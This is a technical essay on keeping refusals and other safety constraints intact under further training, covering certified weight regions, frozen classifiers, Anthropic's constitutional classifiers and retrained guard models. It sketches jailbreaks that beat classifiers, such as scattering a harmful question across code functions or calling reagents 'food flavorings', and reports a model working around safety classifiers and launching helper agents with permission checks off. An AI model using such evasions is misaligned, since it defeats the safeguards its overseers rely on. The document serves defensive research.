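Here g_θ is the trainable model. If updates can change only θ, a request that scores 0.5 or more is guaranteed a refusal whatever weights training produces. Proving this doesn't require searching through the reachable weights.

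The frozen part also has to receive the request directly. If its input came from trainable layers, training could change that input until a harmful request looked the same as a harmless one. Freezing only the last few layers of a network is therefore not enough.

An ordinary language model has no internal layer that meets both conditions. Each layer adds its result to a running state that passes up through the network, and later layers can add something that cancels it. The first column of a progressive network meets both conditions for its own output, but the system as a whole loses the guarantee if a trainable component selects which column's output to use. A frozen part that reads the request directly and can override everything else is in effect a separate classifier.

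The guarantee depends on how accurate the score s is. If s misses 2% of the harmful requests in some population, the average violation score on that population can never exceed 0.02, however badly g_θ changes. If the constraint applies to the worst request instead of the average, a single miss can break it. Freezing the rule also makes its false alarms permanent. The question about the stuck process scores 0.6, so the model will always refuse it, however much programming data it is trained on.

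## Certified regions of weight space

A developer can leave the decision rule trainable and still guarantee some refusals by limiting how far training can move it. In the two-part example, where the model refuses if w · s(x) ≥ 0.5, suppose the developer resets the trainable weight w to 0.6 whenever training pushes it lower. After any update, the model will still refuse every request that scores 0.84 or more, including the request for nerve-agent instructions, which scores 0.98. It can still learn to answer the question about the stuck process, which scores 0.6.

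Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues extend this idea to networks with many weights. They compute a range for every weight and prove that the network satisfies the constraint as long as each weight is within its range. Later training can use any data and any method that keeps the weights within these ranges. This is the strongest reply so far to the argument that nobody can guarantee a constraint in weights that keep changing.

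### Locally invariant domains

To build a δ-safe update mechanism, which keeps the average violation score within δ whatever the new data, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues start from a locally invariant domain. This is a connected set T of weight values that contains the current weights and satisfies

for every θ′ in T: E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ

Here φ scores one example, and E is the average over the data on which the developer defined the constraint. The condition mentions neither the new data nor the training method. Any training method therefore becomes δ-safe if the developer adds a projection, Π_T, which replaces weights outside T with the nearest weights inside it:

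θ_new = Π_T(θ + M(θ, D′))

In practice T is a box, with a minimum and maximum value for each weight, so the projection moves any weight outside its range to the nearest end. Because this clipping happens after the optimiser's step, an optimiser such as AdamW can't undo it the way it can undo a projection of the gradient.

In the model with two weights, the weights start at (−1, 0), and the constraint holds as long as w₁ is at most 0. A suitable box lets w₁ range from −2 to 0 and w₂ from −3 to 3. When the model learns to output 2 on the input (1, 1), both weights rise together until they reach (0, 1). Clipping then holds w₁ at 0 while w₂ continues to 2, so the model learns the task without breaking the constraint. If the new task contradicts the constraint, clipping stops w₁ at the end of its range and the model does not learn the task.

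Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest domain they can certify, because the best weights in a larger box are at least as good for a new task as the best weights in a smaller box inside it.

When a developer adds a constraint, the weights have to stay in the overlap of the old box and the new one. Suppose the model with the harm score must also answer first-aid questions, which score up to 0.4. It does so whenever w is below 1.25, so w can now move only between 0.6 and 1.25. Each further constraint either shrinks the overlap or leaves it unchanged.

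### Bounding the output over a whole box

A box contains too many sets of weights to test one at a time, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers.

For example, a unit might receive the input (1, 2), with its first weight anywhere in [0.9, 1.1] and its second anywhere in [−0.6, −0.4]. Its lowest possible output is 0.9 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.3, and its highest is 1.1 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.3. If the constraint is that the output must not exceed 0.5, the developer has proved that it holds for this input after any update that keeps the weights within these ranges.

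The calculation continues through the next layer in the same way. A common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, which turns [−0.3, 0.3] into [0, 0.3]. Multiplying by a weight in [1.9, 2.1] then gives a result in [0, 0.63]. For a network that sorts inputs into classes, the last step checks whether the lowest possible score of the correct class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class. If it is, every set of weights in the box classifies that example correctly. The whole calculation takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network once.

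Verification researchers more often fix the weights and vary the input, to check, for example, that small changes to an image can't change its label. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out that weights can vary too, for instance when radiation flips a bit in a computer's memory. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) traces the idea of certifying regions of weights to work on Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value.

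Interval bounds are always valid, but they can be much wider than necessary. Suppose a unit's output can lie anywhere in [0.9, 1.1], two later units each copy it, and the network subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the copies as if they varied independently and gives [−0.2, 0.2].

This gets worse with depth. Suppose each unit adds up 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. If every input can vary by ±0.01, the sum can vary by ±0.1, which is ten times as much. Three such layers multiply the uncertainty by a thousand, although inactive units reduce the growth in practice. Some of this growth reflects real worst cases and some is an artefact of the method. A range in an early layer therefore uses up far more of the permitted violation than an equally wide range in a late one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in deep enough networks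 the early layers are effectively frozen.

*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest weight change that breaks a prediction. If the constraint depends on that prediction, no certified box can include that change, so such results could help show how much of a box's narrowness is unavoidable.

### InterContiNet

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) had already used interval arithmetic to protect earlier tasks. Its algorithm, InterContiNet, gives each weight a centre and a radius, and the resulting intervals together form a box in weight space. For each new task, it first trains the centres while keeping them inside the previous box. It then makes each radius as large as that box allows, and shrinks the radii until the network provably gets enough of the new task's training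 examples right everywhere in the new box. Each box lies inside the previous one, so the guarantees for earlier tasks carry over.

A single threshold sets the balance between stability and plasticity. In one run on pictures of clothing, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task. A threshold of 95% then guarantees that its accuracy on that task's training examples will never fall below about 90.5%. Higher thresholds produce smaller boxes, which leave less room for later tasks.

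InterContiNet also avoids the computation that Knoblauch and colleagues showed to be hard, which is hard because sets of acceptable weights can have very irregular shapes. The overlap of two boxes is another box, and a computer can find it by comparing their endpoints for each weight. This doesn't solve the original problem, because a box leaves out many acceptable weights. The algorithm can therefore miss a solution that exists, and it gives up some learning as a result.

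Wołczyk and colleagues tested the algorithm on Split-MNIST, which divides the ten handwritten digits into five pairs that a network learns one after another. When each test image came with a label for its pair, the network's final accuracy was 98.9%, against 97.0% for elastic weight consolidation (EWC). When the network had to choose among all ten digits without that label, it scored 40.7%, against 18.9% for EWC and 49.4% for Learning without Forgetting. A network trained on all the digits together scored 98.5%.

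The guarantees were much weaker on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The researchers set the accuracy threshold at 10%, below the 50% expected from guessing on a two-class task. Actual accuracy was much higher, at 72.6% when the network was told which task it faced, but nothing guaranteed that it would stay there. The guarantees also covered only the training examples. The method couldn't handle batch normalisation, a common type of layer that depends on running averages of the network's activity, because changes in those averages can't be predicted.

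A successor, *HINT* (Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues, 2024), uses a second network to generate the ranges. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues consider its guarantee not strictly sound, because the method places no hard limits on changes to the second network's weights.

### Searching for a useful box

InterContiNet accepts the first box that meets its threshold. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for the largest one by maximising

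L(α, λ) = |T(α)| + λ(δ − (1/n) Σ_i φ_IBP(T(α), x_i, y_i))

Here α lists the ends of all the ranges, |T(α)| is the size of the box, and φ_IBP is the worst violation on an example that interval arithmetic can't rule out. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty for violations. The search uses primal-dual optimisation, which alternates between two steps. One step raises λ if the box breaks the limit and lowers it if the box is below it. The other adjusts the ranges to increase L, so the box grows until the penalty outweighs the gain in size.

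The search uses the probability that the network gives to the correct class rather than accuracy, which jumps when an answer changes from right to wrong and so provides no gradient to follow. The search can also finish slightly over the limit, so the researchers recompute the worst case for the finished box using true accuracy, and base the certificate only on that result.

In an example with two tasks, smaller boxes from early rounds allowed the best learning of the second task. The box was still growing after 1,000 rounds, but the later rounds seemed to enlarge it by widening the ranges of weights that barely affect the output, while narrowing the ranges of those the second task needed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save boxes along the way, certify each one, and project later updates onto either the closest box or the one with the lowest loss on the current batch.

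This takes longer than ordinary training but is still practical for a small network. Learning two Split-MNIST tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 without protection and 70 with InterContiNet. The paper attributes most of the extra time to computing the box, but by its figures that step took 13 of the 27 extra seconds, just under half.

### The correction for a finite test set

The definition of δ-safety concerns an average over a whole population, and a developer has only a sample. If the violation score lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality supplies a margin that makes up for this. With N test cases and an allowed probability β of being wrong, the developer can certify the limit δ if

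average violation on the test cases ≤ δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

With 10,000 test cases and 99.9% confidence, the margin is √(6.91 / 20,000), or about 1.9 percentage points. To certify a violation rate of at most 5%, the developer needs a worst-case rate of at most 3.1% on those cases. Chebyshev's inequality, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also consider, can require a margin of almost 16 points with the same data.

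The cases have to be independent random draws from the population, and the developer can't have used them in choosing the box. If the developer certifies ten saved boxes on the same cases, the margin rises to about 2.1 points, because any of the ten certificates could be wrong.

Hoeffding's inequality is a poor tool for very strict limits. With a margin of 1.9 points, it can't certify a limit of 1% even if no violation occurs in 10,000 cases. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes puts the true rate below 0.07% with the same confidence, but only if interval arithmetic rules out a violation in all 10,000 cases, throughout the box.

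### Results on small networks and classifier heads

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their method on Split-MNIST, using a network with two small convolutional layers and one dense layer, and averaged the results over 100 runs. The method was competitive with established methods when the network had to choose among all the digits it had seen, and it also guaranteed a minimum accuracy regardless of later training. InterContiNet's boxes often collapsed until little learning was possible.

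The researchers also tried storing examples from all the earlier tasks. When the network couldn't learn a new task well enough inside its box, they used these examples to compute a new box around its latest weights. Resetting the anchor of a penalty is similar and lets small losses accumulate, but a new box must meet the original limit on the original tasks, so violations can't build up in the same way. With 15,000 stored examples, the method outperformed A-GEM in the hardest version of the test. However, each new box used only 200 stored examples per task, which gives a Hoeffding margin of 13 points at 99.9% confidence.

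For Split-CIFAR10, all of a ResNet18, a standard image network, was trained on the first pair of classes, and only its last layer was trained after that. When every task was to tell animals from vehicles, but with different animals and vehicles each time, the method was consistently more accurate than the alternatives. Its guaranteed minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy the other methods achieved, as expected for a worst case. Learning to tell all the classes apart remained extremely difficult for every method.

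In the experiments with language models, the researchers certified an even smaller part of the system. Five existing models with frozen weights turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The researchers trained a single linear layer to detect hate speech in the Jigsaw collection of online comments, certified a box for that layer, and then trained it further on each of five other hate-speech datasets. In every case the certificate guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on Jigsaw, but this slightly reduced performance on some of the new datasets. They got similar results when they trained a classifier to recognise positive and negative opinions in English and then in other languages.

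Some of the certified classifiers matched or beat an EWC baseline on the new data. That comparison is hard to interpret because all five hate-speech classifiers were compared with a baseline that used one embedding model, M2-BERT. A certified classifier could beat that baseline just by starting from better embeddings.

These classifier heads are the easiest case for interval arithmetic. They have only one layer, so the bounds for each example are exact and there are no early layers to freeze. Each head has a few thousand weights. Certifying a head this way is sensible for a content filter that needs regular updates, but it falls far short of certifying the refusals of a model that writes its own answers.

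### The price in plasticity

A box can be large and still leave a network almost unable to learn. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that a network trained with an ordinary box reached an accuracy of only 0.20 on the second Split-MNIST task when it had to distinguish the new digits from the old ones.

They then used a small sample of data resembling the second task to estimate how much each weight would matter for that task. They froze the weights with the lowest estimates and searched for a box over the rest. With 82.5% of the weights frozen, accuracy on the second task rose to 0.73, because freezing them reserved the permitted violation for the weights that the task needed. Freezing 95% left too few of those weights, and accuracy fell below 0.10.

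Without a preview of the second task, the researchers could only freeze the weights that mattered most for the first, which raised accuracy to 0.39 at best. Results varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.18 even for the best setting with a preview.

The network still satisfies the constraint if the developer's preview of the next task is wrong, but it learns that task badly. Many developers could make a reasonable guess. A company that plans to add Portuguese or tax advice to a chatbot, for example, can collect some samples first. Predicting the next task is harder when a model learns from whatever its users do.

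### Certifying every state instead of an average

Anisimov and colleagues, including Wicker, who also worked on the earlier paper, adapted the method to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. Their version applies the safety requirement to every situation in which the agent could do something unsafe, so a good average can't make up for one bad choice.

They tested it in small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, an agent has to cross a lake without falling into any of its holes. It first learned one map and then trained on another with the holes in different places. On the original 4×4 map, the researchers checked each square where at least one move was unsafe:

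| Method | Squares with a safe choice | Safe journeys, old map | Success, new map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With EWC, the agent chose safely on 94% of the squares, but 40% of its journeys still ended in a hole. The average is misleading because one bad square on the route is enough to cause a fall. SafeAdapt learned the new map just as well and stayed safe on the old one. On larger maps, up to 8×8, it remained perfectly safe on the old map and did slightly worse on the new one.

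The proof requires that if three of four possible moves are safe, the agent gives those three a combined probability of more than 75%. At least one of them then has more than 25%, and the unsafe move has less than 25%, so the most probable move is safe. The proof uses interval arithmetic to check that this condition holds on every dangerous square, for every set of weights in the box.

This depends on the agent always taking its most probable move. Chatbots usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so they would choose an unsafe option with a 20% probability one time in five. The developer also has to list every dangerous situation, which is easy on a 16-square lake but impossible for the prompts that people might send to a chatbot. Anisimov and colleagues' theorem also doesn't guarantee that the box contains any weights with which the agent reaches the goal, so an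 agent could be safe but useless.

### What certified regions refute

The two-weight model showed that shared weights don't rule out a guarantee, and certified regions extend this result to trained networks. In the Split-MNIST experiments, old and new tasks shared the same weights, and the minimum accuracy held without any restriction on the later data. The argument from the stability–plasticity tradeoff also assumes that developers don't know what a network will have to learn later. That uncertainty affected how much the network could learn, but not whether the guarantee held.

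Like any δ-safe mechanism, clipping protects against malicious training data but not against someone who has the weights and trains them without clipping. Its guarantee also falls far short of the one people usually want for a chatbot, because it covers only average performance on a fixed population, so it doesn't cover new ways people invent to ask for something dangerous.

The certificates are stronger than δ-safety requires in one respect, because they cover individual examples as well as the average. A 1% limit on average failures would, on its own, let each update fail on a different 1% of requests. Interval arithmetic checks each example separately and counts it as safe only if every set of weights in the box handles it correctly. A developer with 1,000 test requests could therefore identify, for example, 950 that the model will refuse after any permitted update. This would be useful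 for a short list of requests that a model must never answer, though the guarantee might not cover a slightly reworded request.

A developer can also calculate which weights a limited change in the training data could produce, instead of forcing the weights to stay in a box. This describes the reachable set R directly. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) does this for datasets that differ in at most a given number of examples, then uses interval arithmetic to bound the loss across all the resulting weights. The guarantee covers only limited changes to the data, so it is more useful for protecting against a few bad examples than for training on entirely new data.

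### Whole language models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a certified region that covers all the weights of a large language model. The bounds would have to pass through dozens of layers. Language models also use attention, which combines information from different tokens by multiplying quantities that each depend on uncertain weights. This multiplication widens the ranges further. The constraint is also harder to score, because an answer consists of many tokens and each one depends on those before it.

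That last difficulty exists even when the weights never change. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to bound a fixed model's harmfulness on one prompt at a time by exploring part of the tree of possible answers. The tree can become very large, and the paper leaves bounds over whole populations of prompts to future work. A certified region would need such bounds for many prompts and for every set of weights in the region.

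A developer can easily keep a language model's weights within fixed ranges without proving anything about the model's behaviour. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) confines each weight of a Qwen3 model to a small cell, so that the model can learn while the codes in its released file stay the same. In one test, a model with 4 billion parameters was trained and every weight was then clipped back into its cell. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, was 3.2 million, compared with 9.33 for the original. Keeping the weights in their cells didn't preserve the model's ability to predict text, and presumably wouldn't have preserved its refusals either. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) defines a ball of permitted weights around a language model's low-rank adapter, but in its GPT-2 experiments the size of the ball depended on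 an unproven estimate of the model's sensitivity.

At full scale, the closest existing guarantees are statistical and apply to one finished update at a time. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) ask a developer to declare, before training, which inputs an update is meant to affect. After training, they run the old and new models on the same traffic and count how often their decisions differ on inputs outside the declared area. The update is certified if the evidence shows that decisions differ on at most 5% of those inputs. They tested models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly on multiple-choice questions.

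When Usama and Qadir used ordinary low-rank adaptation to teach a model a subject or a policy, only about 7% to 36% of the decisions that changed were inside the declared area. They got much better results by also training the new model to reproduce the old model's decisions on unlabelled questions in the same format. Many of these updates received the 5% certificate after a few hundred to a few thousand samples, and most of the large intended changes remained.

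Unlike a certified region, this certificate can't cover the next update until someone has trained and tested it. The 5% limit is also an average over traffic. If harmful requests make up 1% of the traffic outside the declared area, an update could reverse every refusal and still earn the certificate, unless the developer tested harmful requests separately.

The method also failed on open-ended chat, where it certified none of the updates Usama and Qadir tested. When they ran an unchanged model twice with only the batching of requests different, small rounding differences altered the substance of 11% to 21% of its answers.

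## Frozen classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs

A filter limits what enters and leaves the system but, unlike a certified region, doesn't limit where training can move the weights. Developers of large chatbots already use separate classifiers as filters to control which requests the main model may answer and which of its answers the user may see.

### The same test for every answer

An input classifier scores each request before the main model answers it, and an output classifier scores each answer before the user receives it. Suppose the main model, with weights θ, gives the answer y to a request x, and an output classifier c gives the pair a harm score between 0 and 1. The system returns

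y if c(x, y) < τ, and a refusal otherwise

where τ is a threshold that the developer chooses. The classifier has its own weights, which the main model's training never changes. Whatever happens to θ, every answer that users receive has therefore scored below τ, as long as nobody switches the filter off. Like the frozen decision rule in the two-part example, this works for a model of any size.

An input classifier guarantees only that the main model never answers a request that scored τ or more. It can't stop a harmful answer to a harmless request, such as when a coding assistant is asked for an ordinary program and adds a security hole to it.

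Both guarantees apply to one exchange at a time. Someone can split a harmful project into many conversations, each of which passes the classifiers. Anthropic stores 30 days of traffic for its most capable models partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

### How many violations get through

An update to the main model can change how often violations reach users, even if the classifier's weights stay the same. If p is the share of the main model's answers that violate the constraint, and m is the share of those violations that the classifier misses, then released violations make up p × m of all answers. If p is 0.1% and m is 1%, one answer in 100,000 is a released violation. If an update raises p to 10%, the rate becomes 1 in 1,000. If m also rises to 5%, it becomes 1 in 200.

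A frozen classifier's miss rate can rise when the main model is updated, because the rate is an average over the violations the main model produces. Suppose the classifier misses 0.1% of plainly worded violations and half of those disguised as riddles. If 2% of violations are disguised as riddles, it misses 1.1% overall. If an update raises that share to 10%, it misses 5.1%.

If an output classifier misses any kind of violation, an update could, in the worst case, produce a model that gives only answers of that kind. The classifier therefore sets no upper limit on the rate of released violations. An input classifier does limit the rate of compliance with any fixed population of harmful requests, as the frozen harm score did, because users write the requests and updates to the model don't change them.

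A model that learns from its users might drift towards the classifier's blind spots, because users see, and so can reward, only the violations that the classifier misses. Models also sometimes get round filters during ordinary work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that internal monitoring caught rare cases of Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it launching helper agents with permission checks turned off. Together these made up less than 0.01% of the outputs monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Claude Fable 5.1, which is on general release, but fewer safeguards.

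### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic generates artificial training examples for its classifiers from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. The rules might allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates the cost by counting the tokens that each classifier reads and writes and applying Anthropic's prices.

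*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an input classifier with open weights, also began with a constitution, which was fixed before any data was generated. The constitution pairs each forbidden behaviour with legitimate contexts that the classifier should still allow, such as journalism, victim support and defensive analysis. Most guard models instead learn from a list of broad categories, and a category such as "violence" includes both harmful and legitimate requests.

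*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that beat the first version of Anthropic's classifiers. In one, the attacker scattered a harmful question across several functions in a long piece of code and asked the model to reassemble it, which got past the input classifier. In the other, the attacker had the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which got past an output classifier that couldn't see the request. Disguises of this general kind made the model less useful to the attacker. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. A more capable model might lose less accuracy, so upgrading the main model could make the same disguises more dangerous.

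The researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request, a batch of tokens at a time, as the model writes. They then reduced the compute the system needed by screening all traffic with a small classifier and sending only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the final version, the first screen is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activations.

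For each version, paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table counts an attack as serious if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious attacks found | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
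| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost fell sharply, and Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The improvement in security is less certain. Testers found only one serious attack in 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate they would have found about four, so the difference could be luck. In more than 1,700 hours, they found no universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning one that worked on all eight questions. They had found none for the two-stage system either, but experts working outside the bounty programme later did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

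The final system's 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic compares it with the 0.38% published for the original classifiers, but the version of the older design in the table had a rate of only 0.073%, so the new architecture explains only a small part of the drop.

When a classifier scores an answer as the model writes it, a user may receive the beginning before the classifier blocks the rest. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on about 7,000 stored jailbreak attempts and counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point. They acknowledge that this may understate the attackers' success.

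### A filter that depends on the weights it guards

The probe weakens the guarantee because its score depends on the main model's internal activity, so an update to the main model can change the score of the same text. The probe screens all traffic and passed only about 5.5% of it to the separate classifier. After an update, a harmful exchange that the probe used to flag might never reach that classifier. When an exchange does reach it, the probe still supplies 55% of the weight in the final score.

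Developers can train a new probe for each new model, and Anthropic's probe for Sonnet 4.5 uses that model's own activity. But each new probe needs its own testing, and the filter no longer stays the same from one version of the main model to the next. In the two-stage system without a probe, both classifiers are separate models, so the guarantee holds however the main model changes, but the system costs about eight times as much to run.

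Combining the probe with a separate classifier also catches more attacks than combining two separate classifiers, because their errors overlap less. The most secure filter for the current weights may therefore not be the one with the strongest guarantee after the weights change.

### Claude Fable and its fallback

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that covered far more than earlier ones. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers it. Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, but Anthropic lifts some of the safeguards for approved users, so the differences between the two products are almost entirely outside the weights.

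With the fallback, the filter guarantees that Fable will not answer a flagged request, but another model may. In Anthropic's tests of cyber capability, the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 did almost exactly as well as Opus 4.8. They also flagged essentially every example in a separate set of harmful cyber requests. Nobody was trying to evade the filter in these tests. An external bug bounty for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

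The classifiers initially triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That is far above the 0.05% of queries refused in the Sonnet 4.5 trial, but a session can contain many queries, and Fable's classifiers cover whole fields of legitimate work. Anthropic blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless so that harmful ones are less likely to get through. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the same arrangement for the current model, with flagged cybersecurity queries going to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries to Opus 5 in most applications.

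### Vassilev's proof

Some researchers argue that no fixed set of filters can be enough. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), published in IEEE Security & Privacy in May, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI guardrails. Gödel showed that any consistent system of mathematical rules that can express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, announced the result on 9 June as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt.

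The proof begins with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. The set of prompts that a policy bans must be infinite, because adding a harmless sentence to the longest prompt in any finite set would produce a longer one that should also be banned. Vassilev then defines a checker, which accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify.

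Let n be a large number and x a banned prompt. The statement "every program that prints x is longer than n bits" is true of infinitely many banned prompts, because only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer. Suppose the checker could verify it for one of these prompts. A program could then search through all banned prompts and all possible proofs, stop at the first verified case, and print that prompt. This program needs about log₂ n bits to store n (20 bits if n is a million) plus a fixed number for everything else, so for large enough n it is shorter than n bits. But that contradicts the verified statement, which rules out any program that short printing the prompt. The checker therefore can't verify any of these infinitely many true statements.

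Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the theorem. The statement that can't be verified is about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, and a filter doesn't need that length. For example, a policy that bans every prompt containing the word "bomb" bans infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies, but a filter can catch them all by searching for those four letters. The proof even relies on a program that can list the banned prompts, which is the task a filter supposedly can't do perfectly.

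A second theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length, and has the same gap. It also includes a case in which short programs can print every banned prompt. The statement about program length is then false, so the checker's failure to verify it is not a limitation.

Vassilev gives better reasons to expect that attackers will get past filters on subjects like weapons. They can use techniques such as metaphor, role-play, gradual escalation over a conversation, and pictures made of text characters. A request to show how people break the encryption that banks use could be about history, academic cryptography or an actual attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also says that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible. These observations about language and past attacks make the practical conclusion plausible without proving it.

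### One narrow constraint

The proof does not apply to a constraint that a program can check exactly. If a company wants its chatbot never to print a particular 40-character password, a filter can search each answer for that string and will never miss it, however the main model's weights change. But the guarantee covers only the literal string. The model could still print the password backwards, or one character per message.

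Constraints on what code does are harder to check. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. So no filter can judge correctly, for every possible program, whether running it would ever encrypt someone's files. A filter can still check some properties of the code's text, such as whether it contains a certain line.

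A filter can still avoid all misses if its developer accepts enough false alarms. It could block every program that it can't show to be harmless, including many harmless ones. A filter that blocks everything enforces any constraint on what the model outputs. Neither theorem rules out a fixed filter that never lets a violation through, but they don't settle how much useful work such a filter would have to block.

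A constraint such as "never give working instructions for making this nerve agent" covers a narrow subject, but the same instructions can be expressed in endless ways, and whether an answer violates the constraint depends on what a reader could do with it. Nobody has defined the constraint precisely enough for a proof. Developers can simplify the classifier's task by blocking the whole subject, as Anthropic did for almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5, but the classifier still has to recognise biology when someone disguises it.

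### Frozen guards go stale

Vassilev recommends continually updating the guardrails. According to NIST, this means constantly testing to find new attacks before criminals do, updating the guardrails against whatever the testers find, and planning how to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

Anthropic's experience supports this advice. The US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic suspended both models, although it found that several less capable models could do the same things. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique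 in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

Other updates loosen the filter. In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution for its biology classifier to describe harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data from it and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5.1's safeguards, released in September, allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but still block searches in compiled programs. Anthropic's published list of what its cyber classifiers should block includes a warning that they may change in response to feedback. Both the written rules and the weights of the model that applies them can therefore change.

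### Updated guards can forget

A guard model is also a neural network, so retraining it raises the original problem again. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tested what careless retraining can do to three guards with downloadable weights: IBM's Granite Guardian (2 billion parameters), Meta's Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters), and WildGuard, which is based on Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned each one on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, the general instruction dataset that Qi and colleagues used on chat models.

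They also tried a penalty that keeps the guard's internal states close to their original values on a set of safety examples:

L = L_task + λ E[Σ_ℓ ‖F_ℓ ⊙ U_ℓ(h_ℓ(x; θ) − h_ℓ(x; θ₀))‖²]

θ now stands for the guard's weights and θ₀ for their values before the update. h_ℓ is the guard's internal state at layer ℓ, and U_ℓ picks out directions that help separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. F_ℓ gives more weight to directions in which the guard's activity is stronger. The strength λ rises when the new task conflicts with the penalty. The anchor is fixed because the penalty always compares the guard with its original version.

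| Share of harmful prompts refused | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 20% |

Hossain and colleagues measured Granite Guardian's refusals on only 20 harmful prompts. It went from refusing 17 to refusing none, a drop too large to be chance. But the difference between 75% and 85% is just two prompts, so the test can't show whether the penalty restored the guard fully or only in part.

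The measure is also a poor fit for guard models, because it searches replies for words of refusal, while guard models are built to classify text. That may be why Llama Guard "refused" only one prompt in 20 before fine-tuning. Its refusals rose after fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues base their finding of partial degradation on the model's internal states, in which harmful and harmless prompts had become harder to tell apart (the separation score fell from 0.62 to 0.47).

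For Granite Guardian, the same score fell to exactly zero, and so did the distance between its average states for harmful and harmless prompts. None of its 20 replies was a refusal or a harmful answer. This looks more like a model that had stopped working than one that had lost only its ability to recognize harmful content. A developer would notice this after a handful of tests. A guard that still gives sensible labels but misses more violations is more dangerous, and WildGuard is better evidence of that problem. On four public lists of harmful requests, with Llama Guard as the judge, its attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. With the penalty, it fell to 3.6%, below the original rate.

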